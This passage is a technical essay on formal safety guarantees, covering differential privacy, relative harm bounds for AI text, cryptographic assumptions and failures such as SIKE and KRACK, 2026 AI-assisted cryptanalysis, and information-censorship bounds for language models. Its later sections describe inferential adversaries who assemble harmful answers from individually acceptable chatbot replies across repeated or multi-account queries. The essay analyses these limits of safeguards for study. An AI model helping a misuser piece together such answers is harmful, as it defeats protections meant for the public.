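Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected in 2011 that differential privacy still depends on assumptions about the data, such as that people's records are independent of one another. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) explain the problem in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, using an example inspired by Kifer and Machanavajjhala's. Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron inherits genes from Ada, so his answer also carries information about her. If both join, someone who sees the published result may learn more about Ada than a single ε would suggest.

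*Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, by Mittal and two colleagues, reports a practical attack of this sort. They used data from Gowalla, a service on which people shared their locations. They could infer users' sensitive locations from differentially private answers and a record of who was friends with whom.

McSherry replied in the comments that the guarantee had not failed. It protects the data that comes *from* a person, whereas Mittal wanted to protect all data *about* a person, including what their relatives and friends reveal. If Ada withholds her answer and people still learn about her genes from Byron's answer, hers was not the cause.

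Tschantz and colleagues make this reply precise by separating two operations. If someone changes only Ada's entry in the database, the probability of any published result changes by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the relationship between Ada and Byron. If someone could instead change Ada's genes before Byron was born, both entries might change, and the limit would be e^(2ε). With ε at 0.1, a 1% risk could then rise to about 1.22%. Differential privacy needs no assumptions about the data to limit the effect of an entry, but limiting everything that others can infer about Ada does require them.

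The reply is correct, but so is the warning that many people who hear the word "privacy" will expect the stronger protection. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also defined a standard called free-lunch privacy, which applies the factor e^ε to any two databases, however much they differ. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) proves that this standard limits what leaks about each entry under any distribution of the data. With a small ε, though, a hospital where everyone tested positive would have to publish almost the same figures as one where nobody did. A guarantee without assumptions can't cover everything people might infer and still leave the statistics useful.

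### The same comparison for text

Tschantz and colleagues note that ε limits what medical researchers call relative risk. They think this explains why people have found uses for differential privacy outside privacy. Those people want a limit on how much one thing affects another. A designer of an AI system could want such a limit on how much the AI's choice of text affects its readers.

Take some other source of answers to the same question as the baseline. Write Q(t) for the probability that the baseline source gives text t, and P(t) for the probability that the AI does. Suppose that for every text t:

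P(t) ≤ e^ε × Q(t)

For any reader r, the expected harm is the harm that r does after each text, weighted by the probability of that text. Since no text's weight grows by more than e^ε, neither does the total:

sum over t of P(t) × harm(t, r) ≤ e^ε × sum over t of Q(t) × harm(t, r)

This guarantee holds for every reader in the widest class and requires no evidence about how people behave. Suppose a reader commits the worst act on seeing one exact version of the painkiller paragraph, and the baseline source produces that version one time in a thousand. With ε = 0.1, the AI produces it at most 1.105 times in a thousand. The guarantee also covers the burglar with the note about the safe. It extends to people who never see the original text, because whatever a carrier passes on, and whatever others then do with it, is also a consequence of the text.

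Differential privacy needs the inequality in both directions, but a limit on harm needs only this one, since it is fine for the AI to give a dangerous text less often than the baseline does. If the AI repeats the leaflet in the box word for word, P and Q are identical and the inequality holds with ε = 0.

The guarantee also limits good outcomes exactly as it limits bad ones, because the proof works for any set of actions. If the baseline leads a certain patient to the right dose 60% of the time, an AI with ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most about 66%. An AI with a very small ε is nearly interchangeable with the baseline, in both its benefits and its harms.

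### Choosing from a fixed menu

The simplest way to satisfy the inequality is to let the AI choose from a fixed list of m messages that people have written in advance. The baseline is a random choice, in which each message has probability 1/m. However the AI chooses, the probability of any message is at most 1, which is m times its baseline probability. So every reader's expected harm is at most m times what it would be under a random choice. In the notation above, ε is the natural logarithm of m.

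Suppose the hospital has four leaflets about painkillers: one for healthy adults, one for children, one for people with liver disease and one about when to see a doctor. For one reader, the chances of serious harm after each leaflet are 0, 1, 3 and 36 in 10,000. A leaflet chosen at random therefore has a 10 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming this reader. The worst leaflet's chance is 36 in 10,000, which is within the limit of 4 × 10 = 40. The limit can't be any lower in general, because some readers might be harmed by only one of the four leaflets.

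The factor is at most 4 even if the AI knows everything about the patient and deliberately picks the leaflet that will hurt them most. An honest AI can still improve on a random choice by the full factor of 4. If exactly one leaflet is right for each patient, a random choice is right a quarter of the time, while a well-informed choice is right every time.

The factor grows quickly with longer answers. An AI that picks one of four leaflets three times in a row has 64 possible sequences. If it can make thirty two-way choices of phrasing in the painkiller paragraph, it has about a billion possible versions. If a random version harms a reader one time in 10,000, the limit on expected harm is then about 100,000, which is useless because expected harm can't exceed 1 on this scale. The menu argument therefore gives no useful limit for free conversation of any length.

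Only choices the AI makes increase the factor. If ordinary software outside the AI picks the thirty phrasings at random, and the AI picks only the leaflet, the factor is back to 4, because the random phrasings have the same probabilities on both sides. A designer can keep the guarantee meaningful by letting the AI make fewer decisions, but the resulting system is less flexible than a chatbot.

To turn the relative guarantee into an absolute one, the hospital has to know how harmful the baseline is, which it could estimate by handing out random leaflets in a trial. If the true average risk among the people receiving leaflets is one in 10,000, then letting an AI choose raises their average risk to at most four in 10,000, even if it maliciously tailors its choice to each person. But the baseline figure depends on evidence about those people and may not hold for a different population.

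### What can serve as a baseline

A silent source can't serve as the baseline because it gives every actual text a probability of 0. Multiplying 0 by e^ε still gives 0, so the AI would again have to be silent. Mixing in a few answers barely helps. If the baseline source is silent 99% of the time, an AI with ε = 0.1 can answer at most about 1.1% of the time.

The inequality therefore requires a baseline that already produces every text the AI might need to produce, and does so reasonably often. A source that produces almost any text would meet this requirement, but it may itself cause a lot of harm. Suppose the baseline is an AI system without safeguards that gives the poison recipe to half of the people who ask for it. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows the new system to give the recipe to 55% of them. If e^ε is 2, it allows the system to give the recipe to everyone who asks. A company could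 truthfully advertise this guarantee, but it would permit nearly all the harm that people worry about.

In differential privacy, a suitable baseline is easy to find. It is the database without Gertrude's data, which is nearly as informative as the full database, so the hospital can stay very close to the baseline and still publish useful figures. The baseline also leaves out exactly what Gertrude wants to protect. Text has no obvious equivalent, because the sentence about doses that a poisoner wants is often the one that a patient needs.

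A pharmacist might be a better baseline. People already accept the risks of asking one about a headache, so a guarantee that an AI's answers are at most 10.5% more dangerous would mean something to them. But the inequality has to hold for every text, and nobody knows the probability that a pharmacist would produce a given paragraph word for word. If the AI often uses a phrase that pharmacists almost never use, the ratio is very large, even when the advice is the same. The designer could ignore this difference in style only by assuming that no reader reacts to style, which would restrict the reader class. A fixed menu avoids this difficulty because its probabilities are known exactly.

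The comparison also assumes that the number of people asking stays the same. An AI system that answers a thousand times as many questions as the pharmacists did could do about a thousand times as much harm in total, even if each answer stays within its limit. Some of the extra questions will come from people who would not have reached a pharmacist, perhaps because it is three in the morning. Without the AI, they would get no answer, and no useful text can stay within a fixed multiple of that baseline.

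## What makes a restricted attacker class defensible?

A relative guarantee can cover every reader, but it requires an AI system to stay close to its baseline. A designer who wants to promise more has to leave some readers out, much as cryptographers leave out attackers with unlimited computing power. Nobody has proved that all real attackers belong to the remaining class. Cryptographers have to argue that attackers have limited computing power, that solving the problem behind a cipher takes more than they have, and that attackers can see and do only what the security model allows.

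The limit on computing power is the easiest to defend. The million machines that would need 38 years to make 2^80 guesses would need about ten million billion years to try every 128-bit key, and no government could buy enough machines to make that search practical. Claims that a problem is hard to solve, or that attackers lack certain access, have a worse record. Both kinds have failed in systems that experts had studied for years.

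### Assumptions that someone could refute

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who has invented a digital signature scheme, a way to show who wrote a message. Alice can prove it secure by assuming that nobody who has seen many valid signatures can forge a new one. But that is nearly the same as assuming the scheme is secure, so the proof adds almost nothing.

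Moni Naor proposed judging an assumption by how someone could show it to be false. A typical assumption is that no attacker who runs for time t can solve a random problem of size n with probability above ε. To test the assumption, the designer publishes a puzzle that people can solve in reasonable time only if the assumption is false. The assumption is better if the puzzle is short and anyone can check an answer quickly.

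In factoring, for example, a designer multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, and anyone who finds the primes can prove it with one multiplication. But suppose the designer assumes that attackers can factor at most one product in a billion, and someone can actually factor one in a million. A challenge with one random product would almost never reveal that the assumption is false.

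Naor lets the solver choose among many products without listing them. The designer publishes a target c and a function h that turns long numbers into short ones. A solution is any two primes p and q of the right size for which h(p × q) = c. Enough products fit the target that some are probably weak.

Naor sorts assumptions by the work of checking a solution:

| Class | Work needed to check | Example of an assumption |
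|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Grows with log(1/ε) | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | Can grow with 1/ε | The RSA encryption function is hard to reverse |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Can also include running the solver's program | A block cipher looks random to attackers who choose its inputs |
| None of these | No known test | Anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know a third |

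If ε is one in a trillion, log₂(1/ε) is about 40, while 1/ε is a trillion.

AES, the cipher that might protect the hospital's scans, is only in the third row. Its attackers can choose each input after seeing earlier outputs, and nobody knows how to turn that interaction into a fixed puzzle. Naor says the most outstanding open problem raised by the classification is to build a fast block cipher based on an efficiently falsifiable assumption. The ciphers in use are several orders of magnitude faster than those based on factoring, but the assumption behind them is little simpler than "this cipher is secure". People trust AES mainly because so many attacks on it have failed, and Naor concedes that the classification doesn't account for this history.

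### What failed attacks are worth

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose a new standard cipher. It accepted fifteen candidates, and their designers spent the next few years attacking one another's work in public. In 2000 NIST chose the one that became AES. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block in ten rounds. Published attacks are clearly faster than trying every key only on versions with seven rounds or fewer. The best known attack on all ten rounds, from 2011, still needs about 2^126 operations.

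Such a competition gives better evidence than a designer's own tests, because a cryptographer who breaks a rival's cipher gains a reputation and others can verify the result. But this evidence is much weaker if successful attackers keep quiet. Researchers at IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew in the 1970s about a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis, but academics published it only around 1990. Until then, outsiders could not tell from the lack of published attacks of this type who was able to carry them out.

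### SIKE and a false assumption

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public network, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers based it on an idea that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011, and entered it in NIST's later competition for post-quantum cryptography. They proved that anyone who could break SIKE could also solve a certain problem about elliptic curves. In this problem, the attacker sees two curves and has to find a secret map from one to the other. The attacker also sees where the map sends certain points, because the honest parties need that information to agree on a key.

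Microsoft offered $50,000 for solving a small version of this problem, which is the sort of public challenge Naor had in mind. In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in the competition for another round of study. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru solved Microsoft's challenge in about six minutes on one processor core. They broke a key at SIKE's lowest proposed security level in about an hour.

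The proof was still correct, but the problem it relied on was easy. Castryck and Decru used the extra points together with a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers knew, so eleven years of study had included little work by people who knew the relevant mathematics. Longer keys couldn't make SIKE secure, because the attack's running time grows too slowly with key length. The designers abandoned SIKE. Other researchers continued with schemes that publish no such points, since finding a map between two curves without them still appears to be hard.

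### Attackers outside the model

In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could learn secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. Cryptographers had already proved that breaking some public-key systems was at least as hard as solving problems such as factoring, but the attackers in those proofs saw only inputs and outputs and could not measure running time. In a simple implementation of RSA, the sequence of multiplications depends on the secret key, so the running time reveals information about it.

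Kocher also suggested a repair called blinding. The computer multiplies each input by a random number before using the key and removes the number's effect afterwards, so an attacker can no longer relate the timing to a known input. Many programmers ignored the problem until 2003, when David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a key from a web server across a local network. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, then turned blinding on by default. Naor lists timing and power consumption among the open problems and asks for falsifiable assumptions about physical devices and about the abilities of human users.

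In 2002 Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre proved that close variants of the encryption scheme in SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, were secure even against attackers who tamper with traffic. Their model treated decryption as a single step, in which the receiver accepts or rejects a whole packet. But a real packet starts with an encrypted length, which the receiver decrypted first to find out how much data to wait for. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson showed that an attacker could learn part of a message from how much data the receiver accepted before reporting an error. Their attack could recover 32 bits with a probability of about one in 262,000, and a failed attempt usually ended the connection.

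The developers of OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, changed its error handling and made it prefer a different encryption mode. Paterson and Watson then wrote a model in which data arrives in pieces and the receiver acts on the length field early, and they proved the preferred mode secure in that model.

Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 that the handshake in Wi-Fi's WPA2 security standard keeps its key secret and lets each side confirm who the other is. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that works even though both properties hold. The attacker never learns the key but makes a device install the same key a second time, which resets the counter meant to keep pads from repeating. Reusing a pad can reveal messages, as it would with the hospital's coin toss. The 2005 model did not cover when a device installs its key or what happens to the counter.

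Manufacturers fixed their devices so that they no longer reinstall a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the counters and key installation in Tamarin and proved the repaired protocol secure. In each of these cases, as with Lowe's dishonest insider, researchers could identify what the model had left out once someone had exploited it, and add it to a better model.

### The factoring records of 2026

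An RSA key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor the product can decrypt the messages. RSA Security published a list of such products as challenges in 1991. The factoring record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* on 19 September. AI agents helped with both records.

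Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The underlying method, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. For a number N, its running time grows roughly in proportion to:

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

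By this formula, a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as Weis's number. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same estimate. A million GPUs would need about a million years to factor such a key. An old 1,024-bit key is only about thirty times as hard to factor as Weis's number. It would take 900 GPU-years, or about a month for a company with ten thousand GPUs. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out memory and other practical limits.

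The records therefore matter to anyone who still uses 1,024-bit keys, and they show that AI agents can do engineering that used to require a specialist team. They don't refute the assumption that factoring is hard. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, says he expects the 862-bit number to take about three times as much computing as its predecessor. Naor had warned that a solver with more computing power than the designer expected could meet a challenge by brute force, and the normal response is to use a longer key.

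In November a rumour spread that AI had broken RSA. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), a likely source was a set of six AI-generated papers from Google Research. Those papers proved the running time of the number field sieve without the unproven assumptions that earlier analyses had needed. Estimates for key lengths are now better supported, but the proof doesn't rule out a faster factoring method.

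### Assumptions that AI systems have tested

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many computer scientists had believed this hypothesis, which implies that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm doesn't improve on trying every possibility for any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation removes the support for every result that assumed the hypothesis, but it gives an attacker no practical shortcut. The flaw in SIKE's assumption, by contrast, let someone recover a key within an hour, so false assumptions can have very different consequences for the people who rely on a system.

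Anthropic's results of 30 November are closer to systems in use. They concern lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which underlie NIST's main post-quantum standards. A panel of 21 cryptographers assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For one family of lattices with special structure, a quantum computer could attack certain problems in time n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. Such a function grows much more slowly than 2^n. For example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, 2^n goes from 2^256 to 2^512, while n^(log₂ n) goes only from 2^64 to 2^81.

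The real attack has much larger constants. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest standard keys, which makes it much less efficient than known attacks. NIST's standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the improvement doesn't directly apply as they scale. The panel still expects better versions of the attack soon. It treats Anthropic's failure to find faster attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure, and asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they made.

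The US agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA announced a more serious discovery on 2 December. AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies withheld the details but said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected.

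Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger alternatives. By 5 December no official source had named an algorithm. If Valsorda is right, the method the hospital and the patient use to agree on a key may be weak even though AES is sound. Whether larger curves would help depends on how much harder the attack gets as the curves grow, which outsiders can't know.

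### What P versus NP would settle

The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. In a 25 November blog post on that week's AI results, Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was close. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that he also believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

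Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that resolving P versus NP could upend modern cryptography, but this is true only if P = NP. If someone then found a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, short-key encryption would fail, though the one-time pad would survive. If the algorithm were as slow as the one that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, attackers would gain nothing in practice.

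A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any cipher is secure. It would show that some problems have hard cases, but a cipher needs nearly all its randomly chosen keys to be hard to find. The proof would also not settle whether factoring is hard, and it would not have prevented SIKE from being broken.

### The argument about "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of two mathematicians who independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and Alfred Menezes have been prominent critics of security proofs since 2004. They object that the word "proof" makes people expect more certainty than a reduction can give. But they don't want to go back to the time before formal definitions. They admit that their own first textbooks considered only whether someone could reverse the underlying function, and so missed most of the attacks that were likely to happen.

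One of their examples is OAEP, a way to prepare messages for RSA encryption. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security proof, and it became a standard. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof didn't establish security against attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Other cryptographers soon found a proof that works for RSA, but its reduction is so loose that the guarantee for ordinary key lengths is weak.

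Koblitz and Menezes also calculated what a well-known theorem guarantees about a random number generator at a key size that people had recommended. The theorem ruled out only attackers with a negative running time, so it guaranteed nothing at that size. Users who had heard only that the generator was "provably secure" couldn't have known this.

Goldreich replied in 2006 that it felt ridiculous to have to defend the theorem-and-proof method, and accused the critics of misunderstanding decades of theoretical research. He has also criticised his own field, writing in notes for a 2013 panel, *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, that cryptographers should learn from complexity theorists how to treat unproven assumptions. Wikström takes a middle position in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (2019), arguing that a break in one system is a reason to trust others less, but that proofs remain a sound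 basis for applications if designers choose their assumptions carefully.

The critics are right that the word "proof" can mislead. The published proofs for OAEP, SSH and Wi-Fi led people to expect more protection than they got. But a proof also narrows the search after a failure, because the fault must lie in the proof, an assumption or the model. After SIKE was broken, cryptographers could tell which problem had turned out to be easy and which related schemes didn't depend on it. An informal argument that a system seems safe narrows the search much less.

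### Tests for a restricted class

These cases suggest six tests for any claim that real attackers belong to a restricted class:

1. The designer states the class in advance. Albrecht and colleagues could identify what the SSH proof had missed because its model was in print. If designers could redefine the attacker after each failure, no attack would ever count against them.
2. Someone could refute the claim, and outsiders could check the refutation. Factoring passes easily and AES less so. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 fail the second half of this test for now, since the public can't examine them.
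3. Capable people have attacked it in public. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew of the new weaknesses. If it did, years without a published attack were weaker evidence than they seemed.
4. The class is stable over time. The number field sieve has remained the best public method for factoring large numbers for over three decades. But AI systems are a new kind of attacker, so a record of failed human attempts now says less about the next ten years.
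5. The designer can raise the margin at a reasonable cost. Longer keys still work for RSA against ordinary computers. They didn't work for SIKE.
6. A repair is available when the claim fails. CIRG recommends building systems so that operators can replace one scheme quickly, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. But the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and a new cipher can't protect a message that someone has already recorded.

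## Can readers be limited by what they know and can infer?

The most formal way to restrict the class of readers is to specify what each reader believed before the conversation and how many questions they can ask. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls such a reader an inferential adversary, who wants the answer to a harmful question and tries to piece it together from answers that each look acceptable.

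The paper contrasts an inferential adversary with a security adversary, such as someone who tries to trick a chatbot into printing malware. A security adversary wins if the system produces a forbidden output, which a referee can check against a set of such outputs. An inferential adversary succeeds to the extent that they become more confident in the harmful answer, even if the system never prints anything forbidden.

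### How much a reader has learned

Write p_before for the probability that a reader gives to the harmful answer before the conversation, and p_after for the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage of impermissible information as:

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

A reader whose confidence in an answer rises from 10% to 90% has a leakage of about 1.98. A reader who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% also becomes nine times as confident, but the leakage is only 0.02, because someone who still thinks the answer is almost certainly wrong can't do much with it. If several answers count as harmful, the designer adds up their leakages.

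The designer then lists the harmful questions and their harmful answers, and chooses a set Φ of priors, meaning the beliefs that readers might start with. The designer also sets a number of questions k and a leakage budget ε. A system achieves what Glukhov and colleagues call information censorship if, for each harmful question:

for every prior in Φ and every choice of k questions, average leakage ≤ ε

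The average is over the system's possible replies. Φ now does the work of the reader class.

This condition excludes the readers who ruined the bound on harm. Someone who commits the worst act on seeing a comma has learned nothing harmful from it, so their leakage is 0. But the condition also excludes most victims, so information censorship is a guarantee about misusers. A patient who mistakes the daily maximum for a single dose hasn't learned an answer on the list, and neither has someone persuaded by the text to do something foolish.

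### Answering one time in ten

Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple system that meets the condition for one question. It tosses a biased coin. With probability t it gives the model's real answer, and otherwise it gives a safe reply, such as an empty string. They set:

t = ε / (largest average leakage from any one question, for any prior in Φ)

If this is more than 1, the system always answers. The idea comes from randomised response, a survey method in which people give partly random answers to protect their privacy.

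Suppose a misuser gives each of two answers to a harmful question a 50% chance of being right. Learning the right one leaks 1 × ln 2, or about 0.7. If that is the largest leakage and the budget is 0.07, t is 0.07/0.7, so the system answers one time in ten. If the same budget has to cover ten independent questions, each gets 0.007, and the system answers each question one time in a hundred.

The same restriction applies to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if safe replies are worth nothing to these users, a system that answers a fraction t of questions keeps exactly a fraction t of its usefulness. If it answers one question in a hundred, a patient who asks ten questions has about a 90% chance of getting no answers.

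One misuser in ten gets the whole answer, rather than every misuser getting a tenth of it. Because k counts questions rather than people, someone with ten accounts or nine helpful friends can also ask ten times as many questions as the designer planned for.

### When harmless answers add up

For several questions, Glukhov and colleagues adapted a bound from Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, who studied a type of privacy guarantee that lets the designer specify what attackers might believe. If no single reply leaks more than ε on average, the bound is:

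leakage over k questions ≤ k × ε + dependence term

The dependence term measures how much each reply has in common with the earlier ones once the true answer to the harmful question is fixed.

*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why the term is needed. One version has three patients, each with an even chance of testing positive. A program tosses a coin. On heads, it reports whether patients 2 and 3 each have the same result as patient 1. On tails, it reports whether the number of positive tests is odd. Either report alone leaves every patient at even odds, so the leakage is 0.

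A reader who gets both reports might learn that patient 2's result differs from patient 1's, patient 3's matches patient 1's, and the number of positives is odd. Then only patient 2 can have tested positive. On average, the program reveals everyone's result within three runs. Since k × ε is 0 here, the whole leak comes from the dependence term: once patient 1's result is fixed, the comparisons determine whether the number of positives is odd.

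Glukhov and colleagues note that the term disappears if a fixed rule determines every reply from the true answer. But the bound can fail in that case. For example, a would-be poisoner knows that one of three products in a cupboard is deadly, and gives product A a 1% chance of being the deadly one and products B and C 49.5% each. The deadly product is A. The system refuses to discuss A but truthfully confirms that B is harmless, and later that C is too.

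| What the poisoner has learned | Confidence in A | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| B is harmless | 1.98% | 0.0135 |
| C is harmless | 1.98% | 0.0135 |
| Both | 100% | 4.6 |

The bound is 2 × 0.0135 = 0.027, and the actual leakage is about 170 times that. Averaging over the replies that the poisoner expected, as in the proof, gives 0.046, which still exceeds the limit of 0.014.

The problem comes from counting only harmful answers. The proof relies on mutual information, a standard measure of how much two things reveal about each other, never being negative. That is true when the sum covers every possible answer, but a sum over only the harmful answers can be negative. A reader can find the harmful answer by ruling out harmless ones, but Glukhov and colleagues left the harmless answers out because they saw no danger in a reader becoming confident of one.

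The worked example still holds. If the system answers one question in a hundred, the chance that it answers at least one of ten is below 10%. A misuser who starts at even odds can't have a leakage above 0.7 whatever they read, so the average leakage stays under 0.07. A system that answers harmless questions and refuses harmful ones is more useful, but the counterexample works against it.

### What an honest user can still learn

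Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on the usefulness of a single reply from any system that meets the condition, whatever its design. They measure usefulness as the information that a reply gives an honest user about the user's own question. It can be at most the sum of:

- the leakage budget ε
- the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the harmful one
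- the information that the reply gives about the harmless answers to the harmful question

This holds for every harmful question on the list and every prior in Φ, so whichever combination gives the smallest total sets the limit.

A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets and a poisoner might both ask how many are dangerous. Anyone who knows the answer to the poisoner's question also knows the answer to the parent's, so the middle quantity is 0, and the parent can learn little beyond ε unless the reply points towards a harmless answer. For a question about bus times, the middle quantity is large and the limit hardly matters. But it is only an upper limit, and a system that decides at random whether to answer each question will refuse most questions about buses too.

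This approach ignores intent, which is the usual difficulty with dual-use requests. It also assumes that someone can list the harmful questions and answers. Listing them is easy for a multiple-choice test. Glukhov and colleagues used such a test and found that replies that looked acceptable individually could leak measurable amounts of harmful information. Listing them is much harder for a real project that could succeed in many ways. A complete list would also itself be dangerous, and outsiders could hardly check it.

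### Which beliefs to allow

The guarantee covers only readers whose beliefs are in Φ. Dwork and Naor's theorem on auxiliary information shows how much one odd piece of knowledge can matter.

The burglar has a note that gives the combination of a safe as the maximum daily dose plus 217. Suppose the burglar considers 100 doses equally likely and is 99% sure that the note is right. Reading the painkiller paragraph then raises the burglar's probability for the true combination from 1% to 99%, so the leakage is 0.99 × ln 99, or about 4.5. If Φ includes this burglar and the combination is on the list of harmful answers, a budget of 0.07 lets the system answer only about one question in 65.

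The answer rate falls slowly as the set of readers grows. For a reader who goes from one in a million to certainty, the leakage is 13.8, and the system can still answer about one time in 200. But if Φ includes readers with arbitrarily small starting probabilities, the largest leakage has no upper limit and t is 0. Since a note like the burglar's could connect almost any fact to something harmful, only a system that never teaches anyone anything meets the condition for all such readers, and the bound is vacuous.

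A designer might hope that a slightly wrong Φ weakens protection only slightly. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) has a privacy result of this kind, for guarantees that limit how far a release can shift an attacker's odds between two secrets. The odds change by a factor of at most e^ε for attackers in the modelled set, and at most e^(ε + 2Δ) for an attacker outside it, where Δ is the distance from that attacker's beliefs to the set. The distance between two attackers' beliefs is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities they assign to the same outcome.

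If the ratio is 2, the guarantee weakens by a factor of 4, which a designer could plan for. The burglar's ratio is 99, because given a particular combination, the burglar is 99% sure of the dose, whereas a reader without the note gives that dose a 1% chance. The guarantee then weakens by a factor of about 9,800. So the guarantee protects against readers who are a little better informed than expected, but not against a reader with a note.

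Adding nearby priors as a precaution doesn't solve the problem of repeated questions. Bai and colleagues construct a program that leaks a limited amount for a range of similar priors when it runs once, but gives away the secret after three runs on average. Adding enough priors would eventually prevent this, but the set would have to include beliefs that the designer considers unrealistic, and Bai and colleagues conclude that this would ruin the program's usefulness. Lecture slides from Duke University (2012) summarise a related theorem by Kifer and Machanavajjhala that any guarantee of both privacy and usefulness needs assumptions about the data and what the attacker already knows.

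Bai and colleagues proved that privacy guarantees need inequalities like those of differential privacy, which hold whatever the reader believes, if they are to add up predictably over repeated use and remain valid no matter what anyone does with the output. For AI text, that means returning to a relative guarantee and having to find a good baseline.

A set of priors does well on one of the tests for attacker classes, since a designer can publish it in advance, but it does badly on most others when used as a reader class. Researchers can measure a language model's belief in an answer, but they can't measure a stranger's, so nobody could detect or report a reader outside Φ. The class is also unstable, because readers' beliefs change whenever someone publishes a paper or asks a different chatbot.

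### Readers with limited time to think

Cryptographers usually limit what attackers can compute but not what they can know. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, used a limit on computation to define knowledge. Under their definition, a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the recipient couldn't feasibly have done alone. They imagine a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could, without calling, make up conversations indistinguishable from the real one, the officer would give away nothing, so there would be no reason to call.

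Knowledge in this sense differs from Shannon information, as *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) illustrates. If Alice sends Bob a thousand random digits, he receives a lot of information but no knowledge, since he could have tossed coins himself. If she sends him the prime factors of a large number he already has, he receives no information, because the number determines its factors. But he gains a great deal of knowledge, because he couldn't have found them himself.

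AI text often resembles the prime factors of a large number, which the number fully determines but which are hard to compute. A system that works through a thousand published papers and writes down what follows from them adds no information in Shannon's sense, yet few readers could have done the work themselves. A rule that allowed anything derivable from public sources would therefore allow the kind of help that a capable system gives.

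Measuring knowledge turned out to be harder than defining its absence. In the 1985 paper, a reporter who can produce a realistic conversation one time in four learns at most two bits. Goldreich and Petrank point out that, by this measure, someone who reveals the full solution to a hard puzzle half the time and otherwise stays silent gives away only one bit. The measure's inventors had also found it inadequate and left it out of the later version of their paper. The measure has the same flaw when applied to a system that randomises its responses. A system that gives a complete answer one time in ten would score about 0.15 bits, however long and dangerous the answer was.

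Goldreich and Petrank prefer to count the bits a helper would have to send for the recipient, otherwise working alone, to achieve the same result. They also show that small amounts can add up. In one example, each of Alice's answers is a single bit, and enough of them let Bob factor a number.

### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that applies to any kind of limited observer. The designer chooses a predictive family V, which is the set of methods that the observer can use to predict something. The usable information in a text is how much it improves the best prediction available within V:

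usable information = (lowest average surprise without the text) − (lowest average surprise with the text)

An observer's surprise is −log of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If V, the set of methods the observer can use, contains every possible method, the result is Shannon's measure.

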